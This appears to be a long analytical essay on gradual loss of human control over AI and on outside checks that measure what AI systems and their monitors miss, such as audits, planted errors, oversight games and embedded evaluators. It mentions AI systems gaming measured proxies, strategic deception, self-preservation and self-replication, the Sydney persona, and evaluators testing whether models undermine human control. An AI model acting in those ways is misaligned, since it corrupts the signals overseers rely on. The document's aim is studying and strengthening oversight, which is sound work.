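The worry is older than modern AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things).

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that people can lose effective control of a machine simply by reacting too slowly, as when a driver hits a wall before managing to brake. People correct a machine only after seeing what it has done, and by then a fast machine may have done a great deal, some of which can't be undone. Wiener concluded that people have to be sure of the purpose they give a machine before they start it.

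The correction signal here is the operator's own view of the results, which may be perfectly accurate but arrives late. If an assistant pays one invoice a second and a bookkeeper needs ten minutes to spot a mistake and stop the assistant, 600 payments will have gone out by then. The weakest premise in Wiener's argument is that the results are permanent. A firm can claim most payments back, or hold each day's payments overnight before releasing them. The argument is more convincing for actions that people can't reverse, and for markets where a firm that slows its machines down loses business to one that doesn't.

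Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different reason in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning works by trying things and keeping what scores well, so it is best at goals that people can measure. For many goals, people can measure only a stand-in, such as reported crime instead of actual crime. As systems get better at improving the score, they find ways to improve it without serving the goal.

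Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 800 of them. Preventing a crime takes ten hours of police work, and discouraging a victim from reporting one takes two. With 1,000 hours, the police could prevent 100 crimes, which would lower reported crimes to about 720. Or they could discourage 500 reports, which would lower reported crimes to 300 without preventing any crime. A system that is told only to reduce reported crime will discourage reports.

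The crime count is the correction signal, and the system corrupts it by influencing the victims whose reports make up the count. A survey asking residents directly whether they had been victims would reveal this. Christiano worries that surveys could fail too, because a capable enough system could learn to make people feel safe when they aren't. This possibility is more speculative, because it requires AI that can mislead a whole population about what they have experienced.

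*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes both halves of Christiano's argument. In the first, which is about measurement, he predicts a possible "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Only the first half belongs to the passive case, because the second describes an active loss of control.

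### Collapse after many small harms

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the *decisive* version, one abrupt event does it, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In the *accumulative* version, the damage builds up:

1. AI causes many harms that are serious where they happen but that society survives, such as manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and job losses.
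2. These harms weaken the things that help a society recover from shocks, including its markets, its democratic institutions and people's trust in each other.
3. These systems depend on each other, so a failure in one spreads to the rest.
4. Once they are weak enough, a modest shock sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

A society's record of getting through crises gives little warning of such a collapse. Suppose there is one crisis a year, and the chance that it causes a permanent collapse is 1 in 10,000 at first. If accumulating harms raised that chance by 50 percent every year, it would be only 0.6 percent in the tenth year, and the chance of getting through all ten years would be over 98 percent. In the twentieth year, the chance of collapse would be about one in three.

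In this account, the main correction signal is public information, such as news, court cases and open debate, which tells people that something has gone wrong. Disinformation and manipulation corrupt this signal directly. People might also miss the combined effect of the harms because they deal with each one separately. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers usually class privacy, bias and disinformation as social risks and treat existential risk as a different subject, so few study how social risks could lead to existential ones.

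The fourth premise is the least certain. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to estimate the threshold, such as using historical precedents and expert judgement, but leaves the estimate to other work. The second premise also holds only if damage accumulates faster than it is repaired. In the example, new laws and habits that reduced the chance of collapse by a third every year would exactly cancel the increase.

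### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control without a collapse. In their scenario, the economy and the state can go on working very well while they gradually stop serving people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today, though imperfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought.
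3. AI could replace much of that labour and thought, and competition will push firms and governments to let it.
4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to insist.
5. The institutions influence each other, so a decline in one can spread.
6. If this went far enough, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might struggle even to survive.

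The second step is the most important part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every society so far has had it.

In the economy, the correction signal is what people buy and at what price. A shop stocks coffee because its customers have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the United States' GDP, and labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers. Prices would still measure demand correctly, but a growing share of that demand would come from AI-run businesses buying computing power and energy.

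Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and households buy 70 of them. If output grew to 1,000 and household spending doubled to 140, people would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall from 70 to 14 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. People might not notice it, because growth would be fast and most households would be better off. These households may not have lost anything they care about. *Absolute disempowerment* is more serious, because AI-run businesses outbid people for scarce things such as land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

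A government learns when to change course from votes and from whether people pay taxes, obey the law and turn up for work. It needs citizens to fund it and to staff its offices, police and army, and those staff can refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do much of the work. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens might see lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services, none of which would suggest that their votes mattered less.

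The best historical evidence for this part of the argument comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states answer less to their people. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, which suggests that outside income alone isn't enough to stop a state from answering to its citizens. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, though, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

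In culture, the signal is which ideas people adopt and pass on. An ideology used to lose followers when it ruined the communities that held it, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write and spread ideas would remove that limit, because they could keep spreading an idea even if it harmed the people who believed it. People might not notice, since they would have more to read and watch than ever, much of it tailored to them and chosen by AI.

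Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern passing from one model to another through public text. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and the later models may simply have been imitating a character in their training data. The example does not show that AI is changing what people believe.

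Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another, as when a state regulates a market, can move the problem rather than solve it. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. It would have the same weakness as the economy, which would no longer need most people's work.

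*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes a shorter account of eroding control, in which society gradually hands decisions to automated systems until it can't do without them. By then, the systems hold much of the effective control. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish this from two faster routes, in which someone releases a harmful AI on purpose or automated AI research runs out of control. In the gradual route, each firm judges by its own results. If delegation raises profits, the firm has no reason to think anything is wrong, and its profits don't measure how dependent the whole economy has become.

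### What carries over from a single system

The arguments about institutions share some premises with the account of how a single self-correcting system fails. In both, good results lead people to delegate more, and the usual indicators, such as a clean monthly summary or rising GDP, don't measure what people need to know. In both, safeguards that look independent can also fail together.

Other premises are new, and experiments on language models don't support them. The invoice firm wants to pay what it owes, and the purchasing manager's email gives the right price. But a society has no such agreed target, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that people often have no external reference point for judging how well an institution serves them.

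The bookkeeper also keeps her authority, so she can correct the table the same afternoon she learns about the discount. A population whose work no longer mattered might fully understand its situation and still have no leverage to change it. At the invoice firm, returning to manual checks would take some of the bookkeeper's time, whereas the institutional arguments depend on the assumption that competitors would drive out anyone who kept people in charge.

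Either failure could therefore happen without the other. Even if every AI system had flawless correction data, companies could still use AI to replace workers, who would then lose the bargaining power their labour gives them. Citizens could still vote out their government even if every firm in the country overpaid a supplier without noticing.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* ties control to reaching one's own goals. On this view, people can lose control when AI disrupts what they are doing, even if no AI system wants or gains anything. The paper rejects the picture, found in many other accounts, of control passing from people to machines.

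One way people can lose control is that AI systems produce more than people can review. Suppose a scientific journal's reviewers can read 100 papers a month properly. If AI-written submissions bring the monthly total to 300, the reviewers must either leave 200 unread or spend a third as long on each. The journal has then lost some control over what it publishes, though the programs that wrote the papers haven't gained it. The paper gives the same explanation for the effect of AI-generated fake evidence on courts.

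People can also lose control by relying on a biased view of the world. A bus company might cut routes that look underused in the data from its timetable app, although many elderly passengers don't use the app. This mistake doesn't require AI, which is one reason the paper concludes that such losses of control have long existed. AI adds places where an organisation sees its customers or citizens only through a system that leaves some of them out.

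People can also lose abilities they need to reach their goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. Without help, they solved 57 percent of fraction problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. Those who lost the assistant also gave up more often. The trials measured performance right after people lost access, so part of the gap may come from surprise or lower effort rather than a lasting loss of skill.

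People can lose a skill without losing control, though. Few people today can start a fire by rubbing sticks together, but those who can buy matches can light a fire more easily than their ancestors could. People can also lose one way of reaching a goal and still reach it, as when a traveller who can't take the planned road catches the flight by another route. Delegation reduces people's control only if it leaves them less able to get what they ultimately want, and many of the small delegations people make today probably leave them more able to get it.

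### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the risks worse but not feedback that slows them down, and that the public in their scenarios is mostly passive.

Jedlička has good historical examples of workers resisting technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

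He also points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Predicting a loss of control to AI could instead help prevent it, because people who fear losing control may organise against it. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Countries will also react differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies, so he doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

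This is a serious objection to any scenario that treats decline as automatic. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns that past success in correcting course doesn't guarantee future success, since only societies that survived can look back. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that governments could use AI to predict and prevent protest, and that countries that held back from AI might become weaker than those that didn't.

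The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the loss people would notice and whether they would keep the power to reverse it. A simple model separates these questions. Suppose delegation costs people 1 percent of their original influence each year, and each year they win back a fifth of whatever loss they notice. If *L* is the total loss and *q* is the share of it they notice, the loss stops growing when:

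0.01 = 0.2 × q × L

Now suppose that people's power to win influence back shrinks along with the influence itself. The condition becomes:

0.01 = 0.2 × q × L × (1 − L)

The two versions give very different results when people notice little:

| Share of the loss people notice | Final loss if their power to respond stays the same | Final loss if it shrinks with their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
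| 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 20% | 28% |
| 15% | 33% | Everything |
| 10% | 50% | Everything |

The last two entries arise because L × (1 − L) is never more than a quarter. If people notice less than a fifth of the loss, their response can never catch up with the loss.

The numbers are invented, and there is no agreed unit of influence, but the model shows what each side has to establish. Jedlička's argument is strongest if people keep their power to respond, because then even a weak response eventually halts the decline. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that people lose that power as they lose influence, and that they notice little of the decline. The second condition may fail for mass layoffs, which are hard to miss, but it is more plausible for a slow loss of influence during an economic boom. Even if people notice the decline, they may not be able to stop it, since Jedlička himself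 says that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks.

### What earlier automation shows

A second objection comes from two centuries of experience. Machines took over spinning, ploughing and arithmetic, and each time many people lost their jobs. But new work appeared, wages rose, and American workers kept their share of GDP. Over the same period, many countries gave more of their people the vote. A prediction in 1900 that machines would leave ordinary people powerless would have been badly wrong, so anyone who makes a similar prediction today needs a good reason to expect a different outcome.

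Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate and why. AI may do both, and it may also do the new jobs that automation creates, which would leave displaced workers with no jobs to move into.

This answer is right about what would be different, but it assumes that AI can do nearly everything people do, at lower cost. If even a few essential jobs still needed people, those jobs could become more valuable as everything else got cheaper, and wages might keep rising. How long that lasts depends on which tasks AI can't do, which we can't determine from the history of looms and calculators.

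Wages would be a poor guide, because a few years of rising wages would fit both the optimistic view and the pessimistic one. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. The share of tasks that still need a person would be more informative, because in the pessimistic case it falls towards zero while wages are still rising.

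People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies instead of working, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Beren Millidge that owners can lose power too. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position, but lost ground to entrepreneurs who profited from the new technology. The comparison supports only part of the argument, because the aristocracy lost power to other people, which is not a precedent for humans losing power altogether.

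### Whether well-aligned AI would help

The third objection is that AI could be the best remedy. People overlook changes in their institutions largely because they have no time to follow them. An honest and capable assistant could read every bill before parliament, tell a voter how each one would affect her, and warn her if her vote was starting to count for less. If people want to keep control, AI systems that do what they want should help them keep it.

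Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend developing *AI delegates* that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But they say that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each system serves whoever runs it. A firm's AI may cut costs by replacing workers, and a ministry's AI may make the ministry more efficient, just as their owners asked, but few of those owners would have chosen the combined result.

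Using a delegate is itself another act of delegation. Someone has to check that the delegate represents its user correctly, and a user who relies on it may become worse at checking. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites research on tools for recognising misinformation. The tools helped while people had them, but after prolonged use the same people detected less misinformation without them.

These replies limit the objection but do not defeat it. In the model above, if an assistant helped people notice 25 percent of the loss instead of 15 percent, their loss of influence would stop at 28 percent instead of becoming total. Honest AI advice could therefore matter a great deal if people got it while they still had the power to act on it. It would help less once people lacked bargaining power rather than information.

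### The state of the evidence

In the most careful recent review of evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues looked for eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. This is a different problem from losing control through many small delegations. Three of the reviewers rated each of the 19 studies in the review on whether it measured the right thing, covered it fully and had findings that would apply outside the laboratory.

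They judged the evidence for six of the properties "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies pointed in opposite directions. They rated the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. The labels describe the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of a disaster. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

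Since the review left out passive and delegated routes, it neither supports nor undermines the gradual case. Evidence about how often AI models deceive people wouldn't show whether governments will go on needing taxpayers. The review overlaps most with the gradual case on persuasion, since AI that could sway public opinion would corrupt one of the signals that constrain governments. But the two persuasion studies in the review took place under controlled conditions, and Uuk and colleagues doubted how far the results would generalise.

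None of these works includes a comparable review for the gradual case, which depends on historical comparisons, economic reasoning and personal forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence after its development, in a way that led to extinction. No data on past cases could confirm his estimate.

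Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to gather better evidence. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws become and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They also list open questions, including how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Until researchers can make that distinction, a change in any of these measures could mean either that people are losing control or delegating well.

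## Which outside checks can find the missing errors

Researchers can't yet measure how much control a society is losing, but a firm can measure how many errors its AI system lets through. To do so, the firm needs information that the system and its checker don't have.

### Random audits

Suppose a reviewer picks *n* outputs at random from those the system has passed as correct, checks each against reliable evidence, and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the passed outputs is wrong, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

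(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical *rule of three*, 300 reviews that find no errors support the claim that under 1 percent of the passed outputs are wrong. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such reviews. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours, while 300,000 take about 14 years of full-time work.

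Audits are much better at finding common errors than at proving that errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of the invoice firm's payments go to the supplier with the missing discount, and the bookkeeper checks 50 random payments a month against the purchasing manager's emails. She has a 64 percent chance of picking at least one overpayment in the first month and a 95 percent chance within three months.

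The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only 80 percent of them, 300 clean reviews support an upper limit of 1.25 percent on the error rate instead of 1 percent. If she compares the payments with the table, she can't recognise a discount that the table omits. An audit also covers only the system and period that the sample came from, so a new model needs a new audit.

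### Planted errors

A firm can measure its checker's miss rate, which the flag rate alone doesn't reveal, by giving the checker errors that the firm already knows about. Suppose it plants 50 errors and the checker catches 30. The miss rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. If the checker flags 2 percent of ordinary invoices and raises no false alarms, the true error rate is:

e = 0.02 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 3.3%

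The checker catches errors in 2 percent of invoices, so about another 1.3 percent are wrong and unnoticed. With only 50 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 28 to 54 percent. The share of invoices with unnoticed errors could therefore be from 0.8 to 2.3 percent.

A bigger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Suppose all 50 were arithmetic slips, but half of the firm's real errors are missing contract terms, which the checker never catches. It then catches 30 percent of real errors instead of 60, so 6.7 percent of invoices are wrong, including 4.7 percent that go unnoticed. The firm could plant copies of errors found through complaints, but that would still leave out the kinds nobody complains about.

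Where the firm plants an error also matters. Swapping two digits in a payment tests the assistant's arithmetic. To test the table, the purchasing manager could agree on a small discount with a cooperative supplier and deliberately leave it out of the table. If nobody noticed, the firm would know that its routine checks can't find a missing discount.

### Two reviewers who work separately

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same files separately. Ana finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ben found 20 of Ana's 40, so he seems to catch about half of all errors. His 30 would then be half of the total:

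estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

This works only if Ana's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether Ben found it. Suppose the files contain 40 more errors that neither can recognise because the evidence is in somebody's email. Their lists wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. The estimate can also be too high. If Ana looks mainly for arithmetic mistakes and Ben for missing contract terms, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they find nearly every error.

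Anthropic's test of permission prompts shows how large the mistake can be, because the company planted all 1,053 dangerous commands and so knew the true total. The classifier blocked 937, the human testers refused 143, and 137 were on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978, which implies that 35 commands got past both checks, but the true number was 110. The estimate left out about two thirds of these commands because the classifier and the testers missed many of the same ones, even though one was a program and the others were people. With two language models the estimate might be further off, since they often make the same mistakes.

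### Recalculating the answer exactly

Ordinary software can recalculate some answers exactly, without relying on a language model's judgement. Dastidar (2026) tested this in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* with Leni, an AI business analyst made by Dastidar's own company. Claude Opus 4.6 edited spreadsheets for 400 benchmark tasks. It wrote formulas with a software library that doesn't calculate them, so it couldn't see their results.

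LibreOffice, a free office program, then recalculated every formula. A small language model trained for the job compared the new values with the user's instructions and flagged any file that looked wrong. Opus tried to fix the flagged files, and the small model checked them again.

The whole system solved 91.25 percent of the tasks, compared with 80.25 percent for Opus alone on a public leaderboard. Better instructions and supporting software accounted for 9.5 of those 11 percentage points. The checking loop added only 1.5 points, or six tasks. The benchmark's answer key shows what the checker caught and missed in the 397 files it examined:

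| | File was correct | File was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker flagged it | 0 | 8 |

All eight flags were correct, and Opus repaired six of the flagged files. But the checker flagged only 2 percent of the files, and 10 percent were wrong, so it missed 80 percent of the faulty files. Without the answer key, a manager would have seen eight correct flags and no sign of the missed errors.

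LibreOffice calculated the formulas exactly, but a language model still had to judge whether the results were what the user wanted, because a formula that adds up the wrong column still calculates without error. The loop mainly caught formulas whose results differed from what Opus had assumed. Dastidar had not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause, but expected that exact rules in place of the small model would have caught many of them.

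When Opus did the comparing itself, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. This fits the evidence that models tend to accept their own errors. But it was a single run, and Dastidar did not test a large model that hadn't written the file, so the difference could equally be due to the small model's special training or to its independence. Dastidar also took the figure for Opus alone from the leaderboard instead of rerunning that test, and nobody outside the company has repeated the study.

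### Autonomy that grows in stages

A firm could use such measurements to decide how much autonomy to give a system. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy. In the first, the agent only makes recommendations and people decide. In the second, people and the agent plan and carry out the work together. In the third, the agent does limited tasks alone while people review them. In the fourth, it works more independently within rules that people can audit.

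In this scheme, an agent moves up a stage only after it has shown that it is reliable and safe, and people can still reverse the change. The description of the stages includes no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests for moving up. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

The value of this approach depends on what the demonstration measures. The invoice assistant gained autonomy because its totals matched the table, which showed only that its arithmetic was good. A better demonstration would be 300 random reviews against outside evidence that found no errors, and a low miss rate on planted errors.

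Even those results might not hold at the next stage, where the agent takes more steps without review. Testing 300 single steps and finding no errors can't rule out an error rate just under 1 percent per step. At that rate, an agent that corrects none of its errors would leave at least one in most 100-step tasks. The demonstration should therefore use tasks as long as the ones the agent will do at the next stage.

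A firm can also restrict what an agent may do, however good its record. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for laboratories in which AI runs experiments through robots, sets limits in advance, such as a maximum temperature. If a command would cross a limit, a separate controller makes the smallest change that keeps the experiment within it. This can limit the damage from an error nobody has noticed. But the controller needs correct sensor readings, and it protects only against dangers that somebody listed. Errors within the limits also get through, such as a 500 dollar overpayment under a 20,000 dollar cap on payments.

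### The Oversight Game

Supervision can also vary from one step to the next. In *The Oversight Game*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford University model this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step the agent has a proposed action, and both players choose at the same time:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
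| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can accept, replace or stop it |

The human can change the action only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work that is too fast or too costly to interrupt. Safety therefore depends on the agent asking at the right moments, as it does with coding agents that stop to consult their users.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. The proof has two assumptions. One is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single shared score, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. If the agent gains by no longer asking, Φ must have risen. The effect on the human is:

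change in the human's payoff = change in Φ + change in the human's private term

The private term covers any effect of the agent's choice on the human that Φ leaves out. The other assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden assumption*, is that this term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. Neither part of the sum is then negative, so the human can't lose. But a bookkeeper who stays in practice by answering the assistant's questions loses that practice when the questions stop, so the assumption fails unless Φ includes the loss.

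A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then follows almost automatically, because anything that helps one player helps the other. Overman and Bayati also prove that if the players have any safe way to play, one of the safe ways has the lowest penalty for asking and overseeing. When they play that way, neither player can reduce the penalty alone without making an unsafe action possible.

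The test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had tools such as email, payments and smart locks. One language model played the agent and another played the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of the risky points and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8 percent of the risky points and 2.7 percent of the safe ones. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how a tired or bored reviewer would behave.

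The rewards also require someone to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. In the test, each scenario came with its risky points marked. Nobody at the invoice firm would have marked a payment at list price as risky, so the assistant would learn to act and the bookkeeper would learn to trust it. The game can direct limited attention to known risks, but it doesn't reveal risks that nobody has identified.

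### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers can get outside information by letting independent evaluators examine their work. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

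In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have since started bringing them in, on different terms.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026) adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis.

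Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Nonprofits can avoid this conflict of interest if they raise money elsewhere, and METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

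OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |
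| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

METR and Transluce come closest to measuring a miss rate, because both look for what OpenAI's own checks miss. Transluce has six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Evaluators have less access than Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with an employee the company hasn't approved. Von Arx argues that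 employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The rules also affect what the public will learn. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet the September pledge, and the published terms support that conclusion.

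Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, colleagues who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

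It's too early to know how many missing errors these evaluators will find. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI can't end before mid-March 2027.

### Incident reports

An incident report can reveal an error that every earlier check missed, and a collection of reports can show a pattern. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

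The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale for such reports. Level 0 means no warning signs, and level 1 means signs only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 means widespread incidents with measurable harm, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. One of the seven warning signs is gradual drift in a model's behaviour. But the scale includes only what people have observed, so the invoice firm would stay at level 0 while it overpaid every month.

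Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic *circuit-breakers* for accidental loss of control, including gradual overdependence on AI. They would work like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. Gruetzemacher leaves aside how to detect the loss, which is the hard part in a slow failure. An exchange can track falling prices, but a missing discount produces no signal to trigger a circuit-breaker. A firm could use a date as the trigger instead, so that the assistant's permission to pay without approval expires every six months unless someone completes a random audit.

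### Late outcomes and the cost of review

Some errors become visible too late for any audit to help. A bank may need two years to learn which of its loans were mistakes. If it replaces its AI system every four months, it will be using the seventh version by the time it can judge the first. Until then, reviewers can only judge whether each loan looked sensible, and they may share the system's mistaken assumptions.

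Reviews also cost money. Suppose one takes five minutes of a 48 dollar hour, so it costs 4 dollars. If 1 percent of outputs contain an error, the reviewer catches 80 percent of those, and each caught error saves 500 dollars, the average review saves:

0.01 × 0.8 × 500 dollars = 4 dollars

The firm breaks even at that error rate and loses 2 dollars per review at half that rate. But it can't calculate this without an estimate of the error rate. A small random audit provides that estimate, so the audit can be worth paying for even when it costs more than the errors it catches.
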